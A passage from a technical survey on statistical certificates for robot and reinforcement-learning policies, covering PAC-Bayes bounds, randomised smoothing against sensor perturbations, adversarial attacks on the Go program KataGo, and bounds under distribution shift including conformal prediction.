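3. Choose the posterior that minimises the training cost plus the penalty.
4. Compute the certificate from the tighter inequality.

The first example is a simulated wheeled robot that must avoid 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders for 100 time steps. It steers by a weighted sum of 20 distance readings. The prior gives equal probability to 50 settings of the weights, so the third step is a convex problem that a solver can handle exactly. The table gives bounds on the collision probability at 99% confidence, along with the values measured in 100,000 new environments.

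| Training environments | Certified average cost | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

Between 100 and 10,000 environments the policies barely improved, and nearly all the benefit of the extra data went into the certificate.

Majumdar and colleagues also let ten steering weights vary continuously, with normal distributions as prior and posterior. Gradient-based training needs a cost that changes smoothly, so they trained on the distance to the nearest obstacle and used actual collisions only for the certificate. With 100 environments, the measured collision probability was 0.075, better than the 0.087 of the 50-setting version. But the certificate was worse, at 0.224 compared with 0.178, so choosing between the two by certificate would select the policy that collides more often.

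The second example is a simulated robot arm that grasps objects using a depth image. Most of the network comes from a pretrained image model, and PAC-Bayes training adjusts only the network's last three layers. The prior keeps the grasp close to the object's centre of mass, which is a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar object. With 2,000 training objects, the certified upper bound on the failure probability was 29.4%, and the policy failed 18% of the time on 1,000 new objects.

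Part of this gap comes from sampling error and does not depend on the number of objects. The average cost over a continuous posterior has no exact formula, so Majumdar and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 sampled networks and added an allowance for the error. When the estimated cost is 0.20, the allowance adds about 0.05. They suggest that more samples would tighten the bound, which would take more computation but no new objects.

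The same network trained without the penalty failed on 22% of the new objects. This suggests that the penalty reduces memorisation as well as producing a certificate, although the comparison used only one network of each kind. The penalty resembles L2 regularisation because, for normal distributions, the KL term contains the sum of squared changes in the weights.

### Priors from a generative model

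For a large network, the KL term can easily make the bound useless. Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and training shifts the mean of every weight by 0.1 without changing the spread. Each weight then adds 0.5 to the KL, so a network with 14,000 weights has a KL of 7,000. With 1,000 environments, the penalty is 1.87, which is more than the maximum possible cost of 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 350,000 environments. Shrinking the spread to make the policy nearly deterministic would increase the KL further.

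A better prior would already favour policies that work. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) builds such a prior using a generative model, a program that produces synthetic environments. For a robot that grasps mugs, for example, the model produces hollow cylinders. The synthetic environments can be unrealistic because the certificate is computed only from the real ones.

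The method first draws 50 synthetic data sets of 50 environments each and trains one network on each. The prior gives these 50 networks equal probability. The engineer then runs all 50 in the N real environments and chooses the mixture that minimises the bound. The KL is at most ln 50, about 3.9, however many weights each network has. However, the method uses the real environments only to choose the mixture, so it cannot improve any of the individual networks.

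Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that flies through obstacle fields, using a network of about 14,000 weights. They compared it with an earlier method by Veer and Majumdar, which trains the prior on one part of the real data and computes the bound from the rest.

| Real environments | Certified cost, generative prior | Measured | Certified cost, split data | Measured |
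|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 0.209 | 0.138 | 0.298 | 0.197 |
| 1,480 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.260 | 0.183 |
| 4,480 | 0.168 | 0.139 | 0.215 | 0.184 |

The generative model here differed from the real distribution only in having 30 obstacles instead of 23, so the comparison favours it. But with 980 real environments, the method also gave a tighter bound than splitting the data did at every other obstacle count tested, from 10 upwards.

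Agarwal and colleagues' cost measures how much of the course remains at the first collision, so the certified cost of 0.168 does not support their interpretation that the drone will fly successfully through at least 83% of new environments. A drone that always crashed after ten of its twelve manoeuvres would have a cost of 0.167 and would never finish a course.

For the mugs, the cost is 1 for a failed grasp and 0 otherwise, so the certificate does bound the success rate. With 500 mugs, it guarantees a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 93% for an earlier method on the same mugs. The paper gives δ as 0.99 for this result, which would mean 1% confidence and is presumably a misprint for 0.01. The "real-world" mugs and obstacle fields used for these certificates were simulated, so the certificates cover new draws from the simulated distributions.

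### New environments or new trajectories

Both of these papers certify performance in new environments. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary for a narrower claim about new trajectories in the same MDP. For the parcel robot, this kind of certificate would use many recorded trips on one floor to bound the average return of future trips on that floor, but it would not cover a floor with different friction.

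Their bound has to deal with the fact that successive steps of a trajectory depend on one another. For T trajectories with rewards between 0 and 1 and a long horizon, the penalty is approximately

√( τ · [ KL(W‖W₀) + ln(√2/η) ] / [ T(1 − γ²) ] )

where τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer matters. With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, KL = 10, η = 0.01 and τ = 100, the penalty is 8.7, out of a largest possible return of 100. With τ = 1 it is 0.87.

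The true mixing time is usually unknown, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly correlations between rewards fade. If the estimate is too low, the bound may be false. They therefore take the largest of several estimates, which makes an underestimate less likely but still possible. On four simulated locomotion tasks, their algorithm performed about as well as a standard one, and its lower bound on the return rose during training.

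*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers new environments. Each environment is a patient with prostate cancer, described by the initial numbers of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells and two parameters for competition and growth. The policy does not observe these values and decides each month whether to give the drug, based on past blood tests and treatments. The two theorems concern a policy with the highest average return over N sampled patients. They bound how far it falls short of the best policy in its class on new patients from the same population. Neither theorem uses a prior, so these are not PAC-Bayes bounds.

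The first theorem assumes finite sets of states, observations and actions, and the number of patients it requires grows with the number of possible histories. If each blood test had only two possible results, 65 monthly visits with two treatment options each would allow about 10³⁹ histories, and the theorem would require more patients than that.

The second theorem avoids this by assuming that every policy's return changes smoothly with the patient's parameters. With four parameters, the shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients. But the cancer model doesn't satisfy this assumption. The disease progresses deterministically and the return is a whole number of months, so under a fixed treatment rule, the returns of two almost identical patients can differ by a full month.

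The evidence that the policy generalises comes instead from a test on 1,000 new virtual patients. The learned policies delayed disease progression for 50.35 months on average, compared with 29.58 months for an existing clinical rule. Since no patient's result can exceed 65 months, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 47.2 months, with 99% confidence, on the mean delay for new patients from the same simulator.

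In all the bounds on new environments, N is the number of independent environments, not the number of time steps. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* that a robot's observations are strongly correlated, because each movement limits what the robot can observe next.

### Comparison with a held-out test

A held-out test is closely related to a PAC-Bayes bound with a KL of zero, because the policy is chosen without the test environments. For a single policy with costs of 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound is slightly tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound.

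The obstacle-avoidance results allow a rough comparison between the PAC-Bayes certificate and a held-out test. Suppose the engineer chooses a policy using half of the environments and tests it on the other half, and its collision rate equals the measured rate in the table. With 100 environments, about 4 collisions in 50 tests would give a 99% upper limit of 0.215, while the PAC-Bayes certificate is clearly lower at 0.178. With 500 or 1,000 environments the two methods give almost the same figure, and with 10,000 the held-out test gives a slightly lower one, 0.093 compared with 0.096.

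A training-set bound is most useful when environments are scarce and the engineer has either a small set of candidate policies or a good prior. Environments may be scarce when each one is a physical object that someone has to scan or a building that someone has to visit. If a simulator can easily generate thousands of new environments, a scenario certificate for the finished policy is simpler.

A large network can generalise well even when its PAC-Bayes bound is loose, because the KL term counts every change from the prior, including changes that have nothing to do with memorising the training environments. Agarwal and colleagues note that older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole policy class, are also often vacuous for neural networks.

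### An average over environments and policies

A PAC-Bayes certificate of this kind bounds the average cost over P, which is weaker than bounding the violation risk. Minimising this bound can favour a policy like the parcel robot's Dash, which had the best average but usually failed on oil.

A bound on the average also limits the share of environments in which the policy can do badly. If the collision probability is at most 0.121 on average, it can exceed one half in at most about 24% of environments. Like a scenario certificate, the bound doesn't show which environments these are, and it covers only new draws from P.

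The average is also over policies drawn from W. Suppose W gives 90% probability to a policy that collides in 2% of environments and 10% to one that always collides. The average is then 0.118, so a robot that draws a new policy for every trip collides on about 12% of trips. If each robot instead keeps a single policy drawn at the factory, about one robot in ten collides on every trip.

The certificate does not cover a single deterministic policy, such as the network at the mean of W, which an engineer might prefer to install. Majumdar and colleagues leave certificates for deterministic policies to future work. Keshari's measurements show that removing randomness can greatly lower a policy's score, although they concern random actions, not random weights. In the Procgen game miner, policies that sampled their actions scored 5.93 on held-out levels, while the same networks scored 0.60 when they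 always took their most probable action. Random play scored 1.17.

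## Certificates against perturbed observations

Scenario and PAC-Bayes certificates assume that the policy's sensors work as they did in the test episodes. In use, a speed sensor may drift, dirt may cover part of a camera lens, or someone may tamper with the readings. Randomised smoothing bounds how much any such error, up to a stated size, can lower a policy's performance. It requires adding random noise to everything the policy observes, which usually reduces performance somewhat even when the sensors are correct.

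### Wrong readings and changed dynamics

Suppose the parcel robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second but its sensor reads 1.0. The robot brakes too late, although braking slows it as usual. This is a perturbed observation, because the policy chooses its action from false information, while the true state and that action still determine what happens next. On a slippery floor, the sensor may be correct and the robot may brake on time but slide further. The dynamics have then changed, because the same action in the same state has different consequences.

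A certificate against perturbed observations does not cover changes in the environment's dynamics. A robot that ignores its sensors and replays a memorised sequence of wheel commands is unaffected by sensor errors, but a sequence that works on carpet may fail every time on oil. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had to rule out this trivial solution when testing on Atari games. The original games are deterministic, so an agent could win by memorising moves. They therefore used versions that randomly interfere with the agent's actions.

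Crawl succeeds 60% of the time on all four floors, but it relies on its camera to avoid obstacles. If the camera shows every obstacle half a metre to the left of its true position, Crawl may hit one on every trip, even though the friction is within the declared range.

### The smoothing bound

Randomised smoothing was first used to certify classifiers. In the version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to output when Gaussian noise is added to the input. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the guarantee: if one class is sufficiently more likely than the others under the noise, no perturbation smaller than the certified radius can change the smoothed classifier's output.

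Kumar and colleagues extended the method to whole episodes. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each component of its observation. An adversary may also add a perturbation ε_t at each step, and may save its budget for the steps that matter most, as long as the total size stays within r:

√( ‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ r

Let p be the probability that the noisy policy reaches a chosen return when there is no adversary. Under any adversary within the budget, the probability of reaching that return is at least

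Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.95 and r = σ, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74. At r = 2σ the guarantee drops to 0.36.

No better bound follows from p, r and σ alone. To prove this, Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the policy wins if the first component of its noisy observation is less than 1.645σ above the true value. With noise alone, this happens 95% of the time. An adversary who adds σ to that component reduces the margin to 0.645σ, so the policy wins 74% of the time, which is exactly the bound.

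The engineer estimates p by running the noisy policy in many episodes without an adversary, so certification does not require finding an attack. The result holds with a chosen confidence, as with the scenario certificates. The number of episodes limits the size of the perturbations the certificate can cover. If all 10,000 episodes succeed, the 95% lower confidence limit on p is 0.9997, and the guaranteed success probability drops to one half at r = 3.4σ.

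The same bound also certifies the average return. In the Cartpole task, an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200, so its average return is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step. If a policy survives all 200 steps with probability 0.95, its certified average return at r = σ is at least 200 × 0.74, or 148. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead bounds the average return directly by solving an optimisation problem.

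The theorem does not require the environment to be an MDP. For example, each test episode could draw a new floor friction value from P, and p would then be the success probability over both friction and noise. The certificate would cover sensor errors on new floors drawn from P, but not a change in P.

### Adversaries that adapt during the episode

The proof for classifiers compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true input and one on the perturbed input. During an episode, the adversary can watch the agent's actions, which reveal something about the noise. Suppose the agent turns left whenever its first noisy reading is positive and right otherwise. The adversary can then push the second reading up after a left turn and down after a right turn. The second perturbation depends on the first noise value, so the two noisy readings together no longer follow a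 shifted Gaussian, and the classifier proof does not apply.

Kumar and colleagues prove the bound for this case in three steps:

1. They replace a randomised adversary with a deterministic one that does at least as much damage. One exists because some choice at each step must be at least as harmful as the average choice.
2. They let the adversary spend any unused budget on the last perturbation, which can only lower the bound.
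3. They move the budget of the last perturbation into the one before it, and repeat this until the whole budget is in the first component of the first observation. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends only on the size of the remaining perturbation and stays the same throughout.

The final adversary only shifts a Gaussian, so the original formula applies, and letting the adversary adapt does not lower the bound. Against a particular policy, however, a well-timed attack can do much more harm than a single perturbation at the start.

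*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the perturbation at each step to ε instead of limiting the total. Over H steps the total is at most ε√H, and the same formula bounds percentiles of the return. If ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. *CROP* treats the perturbations as one long vector, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues also covers adversaries that adapt within this limit.

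### Certifying single actions

Earlier work certified that an attack could not change the agent's action at any step. Such a certificate fails if even one action might change, although many actions, such as moving the paddle in Pong while the ball is far away, have little effect on the return. The bound on the return holds even if an attack changes the agent's actions.

Certificates for single actions can still show where a policy is weak. Wu and colleagues average the agent's estimate of each action's value over the noise and choose the action with the highest average. If the two best actions have averages of 0.9 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, no perturbation smaller than 0.51σ can change the choice. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically during play for every training method they tested.

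They also use these radii to search for the worst possible episode. At each step, the radii determine which actions a perturbation of size ε could cause, and the algorithm follows every resulting branch. The lowest return it finds is a guaranteed minimum, rather than a bound on an average or percentile. The search requires a deterministic environment and a finite set of actions, and the number of branches can grow very quickly.

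### Certified scores and attacked scores

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Mountain Car, and shortened versions of Pong and Freeway. They computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified average reward was higher than the average reward undefended agents achieved under attack. An undefended Cartpole agent that used the last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest. The memory that helps a policy infer friction can therefore also give an attacker more inputs to exploit.

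Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents and found that they scored well above their certificates, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Attacking a smoothed agent is difficult because each action depends on a single noise draw, which the attacker cannot predict.

The method failed on full games of Pong, which last until one player has scored 21 goals. The bound assumes the worst case, in which an early perturbation affects all later rewards, but disturbing one round of Pong barely affects the next. An attacker needs five times the total budget r to disturb each of 25 rounds as much as a single round, because the squares of the perturbations add up. The agent can't tolerate any more noise in the longer game, so the guarantee weakens. With p = 0.95, raising r from σ to 5σ lowers it from 0.74 to 0.0004.

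Wu and colleagues certified agents trained with nine existing methods, then attacked them. Every score under attack was at or above the certified score. The minimum from the branch search equalled the score under attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so in those cases the certificate could not have been higher. Some methods had the same score under attack but very different certificates, so a good result against one attack did not imply a good guarantee.

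In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the certified return through training. Earlier methods added noise during training but were not designed to increase the certified radius. CAMP adds a penalty when the values of the two best actions are close, and trains the policy to imitate a second network that learns in the usual way. In one version of Cartpole with σ = 0.4, this doubled the certified return for total perturbations between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in most tasks.

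Across 10,000 Cartpole games, the smallest gap between the two best action values was zero for agents trained by the earlier methods and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents. In states with gaps this small, a tiny perturbation may still change the action.

In 1,000 attacked episodes per setting, agents again scored higher than their certificates. Wang and colleagues say this is because the certificate covers the worst possible attack and because their own attacks spent the budget from the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging moments. The attacked scores may therefore overstate how well the agents would do against a better attacker.

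### The cost of the noise

More noise makes the policy less sensitive to a perturbation of a given size, but it also lowers p. Suppose raising the noise from σ = 1 to σ = 2 lowers p from 0.95 to 0.85. The table gives the resulting guarantees.

| Total perturbation r | Guarantee with σ = 1 | Guarantee with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

A larger noise level is better only against large perturbations. How much noise a policy tolerates depends on the task. Wu and colleagues used noise levels of up to 1.0 in Freeway, but in Pong a level between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods. Wang and colleagues report that a noisy agent's certified return is significantly lower than its return without noise, and that the certified return drops rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows.

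CAMP's own penalty lowers scores only slightly by comparison. When Wang and colleagues trained agents without noise, CAMP scored 195.8 out of 200 in one version of Cartpole, compared with 199.5 for the standard method, and the two methods scored about the same in three other tasks.

These certificates can be limited to very small perturbations. The Atari agents see images of 84 by 84 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, and the largest noise level that Wang and colleagues certified was σ = 25.5. With a total budget of r = σ, an attacker can change one pixel in one frame by 25.5 levels, or every pixel in that frame by 0.3 levels. Brightening a single frame by 1% of the range requires a budget of 8.4σ, at which the bound is practically zero. The certificates therefore cover subtle tampering but not an ordinary change in lighting, although a policy may well cope with one.

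### Training against known attacks

Another approach is to generate attacks and train the policy to withstand them. This often helps, but like the disturbance players used in worst-case training, it gives no certificate. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes the result as a cycle in which researchers break each new defence with another kind of attack.

KataGo, for example, is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained only to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although they lose to human amateurs. Their main strategy, which human experts can copy, is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring.

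A certificate against perturbed observations would not apply to these games, because KataGo receives the correct board position. A new opponent changes the dynamics instead, since the opponent's moves are part of how the environment responds.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether the original type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. In the table, search is the number of continuations the defender simulates per move. For KataGo, 64 is enough for superhuman play.

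| Defence | Defender's search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others used variations on the ring attack that humans see as similar. The first adversary needed about 6% of the computation used to train its target, and the third needed less than 5%.

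The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defender won most games against every earlier adversary when it had enough search. The new adversary in the third row won only 4% of games when the defender's search rose to 4,096. This low rate does not establish that the defender is safe, because the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same defender at a search of 65,536.

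Tseng and colleagues found that they could defend against any fixed attack, but over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster way to find weaknesses, which searches for a diverse set of situations in which a policy fails, without training an adversary. MADRID could supply more attacks to train against.

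## Extending a certificate to a shifted distribution

Scenario and PAC-Bayes certificates cover new environments drawn from the training distribution P. They can also give a bound under a different deployment distribution Q if the engineer can state how far Q may lie from P. This limit defines a set of distributions over environments, whereas the uncertainty sets of robust MDPs contain transition models. The policy stays fixed at first, and the engineer can measure the distance between P and Q in several ways.

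### The total variation rule

The probability of any event differs between P and Q by at most their total variation distance d. The violation risk at a certified level J̃ is such a probability, so

r_Q(π, J̃) ≤ r_P(π, J̃) + d

A distance of 0.05 raises the drone certificate's risk bound from 2.7% to 7.7%. The confidence stays at 99%, because still only an unlucky draw of test environments from P can make the certificate false. The same rule applies to average costs if each cost lies between 0 and 1, so a PAC-Bayes bound of 0.121 becomes 0.171.

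In the parcel robot's garage, where 40% of the floors are oily instead of 5%, d is 0.35 if the other three floors keep their relative proportions. Steady's true risk at the level 0.80 rises by the full 0.35, because the shift adds probability only to floors where Steady falls short. In an office without oil, the true risk drops to zero, but d is 0.05 and the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, because d doesn't reflect whether a shift helps or harms.

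If P and Q have no environments in common, the event "the environment comes from the support of Q" has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q. The distance d is then 1, however similar the environments are, and the rule gives only the trivial bound that the risk is at most 100%. For example, d is 1 if training friction ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and every deployment floor has a friction of 0.09. It is also 1 if training friction varies continuously over that range and the robot will work on a single floor with a friction of exactly 0.45. That value lies within the support of P but has probability zero under P, so the policy could fail there without violating the certificate.

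### Likelihood ratios and Hellinger balls

The likelihood ratio w(θ) = q(θ)/p(θ) is how many times as common an environment is under Q as under P. If no ratio exceeds B, the risk under Q is at most B times the risk under P. For B = 2, a 2.7% bound under P becomes 5.4% under Q. An engineer who knows every ratio can also estimate the risk under Q directly by weighting each test result by its ratio, but this reduces the effective sample size. In the garage, the ratio is 8 for oil and 0.63 for the other floors, so 300 test floors from P are about as informative as 84 from the garage.

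Other bounds need only a radius. The f-divergences are a family of distances that includes the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, and the Hellinger distance H is closely related to them. For discrete environments, H² = 1 − Σ√(p·q). It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the average loss under every Q within a Hellinger distance ρ of P. They developed the bound for classifiers, but it requires only that the loss has a known maximum. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, it becomes

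r_Q ≤ r + (1 − 2r)·ρ²(2 − ρ²) + 2(1 − ρ²)·√( r(1 − r)·ρ²(2 − ρ²) )

where r is the risk under P and ρ² is at most 1 − √r. With r = 2.7% and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 5.5%. Distributions in this ball can be up to 0.071 apart in total variation, so the total variation rule would allow 9.8%. The Hellinger bound is lower because a small Hellinger distance limits how much probability a rare event can gain.

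The table shows all three bounds for Steady's move to the garage, where the true risk is 40%. One column uses the true risk under P, and the other uses the 8.7% the engineer certified with 300 floors.

| Bound | Distance to the garage | From the true 5% | From the certified 8.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.35 | 40% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio | At most 8 | 40% | 70% |
| Hellinger | 0.32 | 40% | 47% |

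If the risk under P were known perfectly, all three would be exact. The likelihood ratio does worst with the certified figure because it multiplies the sampling error by eight along with the risk. For a certified risk of 2.7%, however, it would give 22%, compared with 38% from the total variation rule.

### Wasserstein balls

None of these bounds helps if Q puts all its probability outside the support of P. If a new polish lowers the friction of every floor by 0.02, the four floors have frictions of 0.78, 0.48, 0.28 and 0.08, none of which P can produce. The total variation and Hellinger distances are then both 1, and the likelihood ratio is infinite.

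The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q, so it is only 0.02. To use it, the engineer also needs the Lipschitz constant L of the policy's performance. With L = 3, as in the grid example, no floor loses more than 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The level in Steady's certificate therefore drops from 0.80 to 0.74, and the risk is still at most 8.7%.

This calculation uses the largest distance that any floor moves. The more common version of the distance limits only the average movement W, so a few floors may move much further. At most a share W/κ of the probability can move further than κ, which gives

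r_Q(π, J̃ − Lκ) ≤ r_P(π, J̃) + W/κ

With W = 0.02 and κ = 0.1, the certificate weakens to a level of 0.50 with a risk of at most 28.7%. The average return is less sensitive and falls by at most LW = 0.06.

The Wasserstein bound can be loose for changes in frequency. Turning P into the garage distribution moves probability an average distance of 0.18, mostly from carpet to oil, so the bound allows Steady's average success to fall by 0.55. The total variation rule allows a fall of 0.35, and the actual fall is 0.22. The Lipschitz constant L must also hold at the new friction values, where nobody has tested the policy. Weber and colleagues note that even computing such a constant for a common type of neural network is NP-hard. For a robot, L depends on the physics as well as the network.

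### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose the parcel robot predicts where it will stop, and the engineer records the prediction error, called the score, on N floors. If the next floor comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. The engineer sets C to the score with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Then

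Pr{ next score ≤ C } ≥ 1 − δ

This probability is called the coverage. With 99 floors and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 0.3 metres, a robot that always leaves 0.3 metres of extra space stops within that space at least 95% of the time. If the score is instead the negative of the policy's performance, C gives a certified performance level, as in the scenario approach.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the recorded data and the new case. The actual coverage for a single set of 99 floors therefore varies around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A larger C can provide coverage with a stated confidence, as a PAC guarantee does. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ recorded scores, or 19 for δ = 5%, to give a finite bound.

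The ranking argument requires the new score to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. Lindemann and colleagues note that this may fail, for example because a simulator differs from the real system.

**Weighted conformal prediction** handles a shift with known likelihood ratios. It weights each recorded score in proportion to its ratio and takes the quantile of the weighted scores, with the new case's own weight placed at infinity. If five of the 99 recorded floors are oily and the robot moves to the garage, a new oily floor carries about 7.5% of the total weight. This is more than δ, so the method gives no finite bound on that floor, because the recordings include too few oily floors for how common oil is in the garage.

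**Robust conformal prediction** gives a guarantee that holds for every score distribution within a distance r of the recorded one. If the distance is total variation, the engineer uses a higher quantile. With r = 0.03, the 98% quantile guarantees 95% coverage, but this takes at least 49 recorded scores instead of 19. If the shift moves every score by at most 0.05 metres, adding 0.05 metres to C is enough. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also describes a set based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows a small change in every score and an arbitrary change in a few.

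### A warning system and a planner under shift

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to a robot's failures. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe, and the system stores the robot's state at each stop. In later flights, the system raises an alarm when the robot gets close to a stored failure state. Conformal prediction sets the alarm distance so that the system misses at most a share ε of failures on average.

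If the failures come from a shifted distribution at distance d, Feldman and colleagues give this bound for N stored failures:

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))·(2d − d²)

The paper uses the inequality as a lower bound, although it is printed in the opposite direction. The bound is also looser than necessary. The alarm region is already fixed when the new failure occurs, so the total variation rule applies and coverage falls by at most d. With N = 25 and d = 0.1, the paper's formula allows a loss of 18 percentage points, while the total variation rule allows only 10.

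They tested the effect of a shift on a simulated quadcopter that could start in either half of a room and hit the pillars in that half. They built the system from 25 failures with ε = 5%, then varied how often the quadcopter started in the upper half. If a quarter of the stored failures come from the upper half and the share rises to three quarters, d is at most 0.5. Their formula then bounds the miss rate at 77%, and the simple rule bounds it at 55%. In the tests, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture, as long as the stored failures came from both halves. When they came only from the lower half, the miss rate rose sharply as starts in the upper half became common, and was fairly close to the formula's bound. The distance between the distributions therefore mattered much less than whether the data contained each kind of failure.

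Rahaman and colleagues reduce the distance by adjusting the calibration data to current conditions. They assume that the shift depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. The planner works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of the observed quantity.
2. During deployment, measure that quantity and generate synthetic errors for it.
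3. Compute a robust conformal bound from the synthetic errors, with a radius r for the generative model's own inaccuracy.
4. Plan a route that stays outside the resulting regions around other vehicles.

In their experiment, Rahaman and colleagues used the average sideways speed of two other vehicles in a simulated two-lane corridor instead of traffic density. They created ten shifted environments, trained the generative model on five of them, and aimed for 90% coverage. When the robot planned its whole route at the start, a planner with fixed calibration data often collided, and one with synthetic data but no robust margin sometimes did. The two robust versions maintained the target coverage and almost never collided in any of the ten environments. Frequent replanning reduced collisions even for planners whose coverage had fallen.

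Four of the five new environments lay between the model's training environments, so the test provides little evidence about larger shifts. Rahaman and colleagues report planning times below half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples and call this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advances in steps of 0.125 seconds.

### Shift caused by the policy itself

Changing a policy can change its environment. If a car drives closer to pedestrians, they may step aside or stop, so recordings made with the old policy no longer describe their behaviour. A smaller safety margin changes the driving policy, which affects how pedestrians move and therefore how large the margin has to be.

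In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) update the policy and the margin together. They start with a margin large enough to be safe. In each episode, they run the current policy many times and compute the margin q that conformal prediction would give for it. To allow for how much pedestrians could react to the next policy, they then add a sensitivity constant β times the change in the car's controls.

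The next policy depends on the new margin, so the allowance does too. If changing the margin by one metre changes the controls by at most L_U, the overall effect of that change is at most κ = β·L_U. When q is below the current margin r, the new margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the new margin is 1.2 metres, and the 0.2 metres above q allows for the pedestrians' reaction.

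In a simulated test with one car and one pedestrian, the target coverage was 90% and each episode had 1,000 runs. The margin settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed on target. Without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered once the margin stopped changing. In a second test with quadcopters, no method had any collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear. That test used κ = 0.6, but the proof that the margin converges requires κ below 1/3.

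In these tests, the safety theorem holds for each episode with 95% confidence. The 5% error probabilities can add up to 100% over 20 episodes, so the theorem gives no joint guarantee. Setting the confidence to 99.75% per episode would give 95% confidence across all 20, and would only raise the quantile from about 94% to 95.5%. The sensitivity constant is harder to justify, because if a tiny change in the car's speed can determine whether a pedestrian waits or steps out, there is no useful limit on the pedestrian's sensitivity to the car.

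Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use likelihood ratios for this kind of shift. An agent can calculate these ratios even if it doesn't know how the world responds to an action, because it can calculate how likely each policy is to take that action. Their method starts from a reference policy known to be safe enough and a new policy optimised for reward. It limits the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, then raises the limit step by step until the weighted loss on the reference policy's data reaches the permitted risk α.

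If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most α + max(α, B − α)·s, where s measures how much the chosen limit depends on any single data point. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation, so the implementation approximates them. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of situations the agent meets stays the same.

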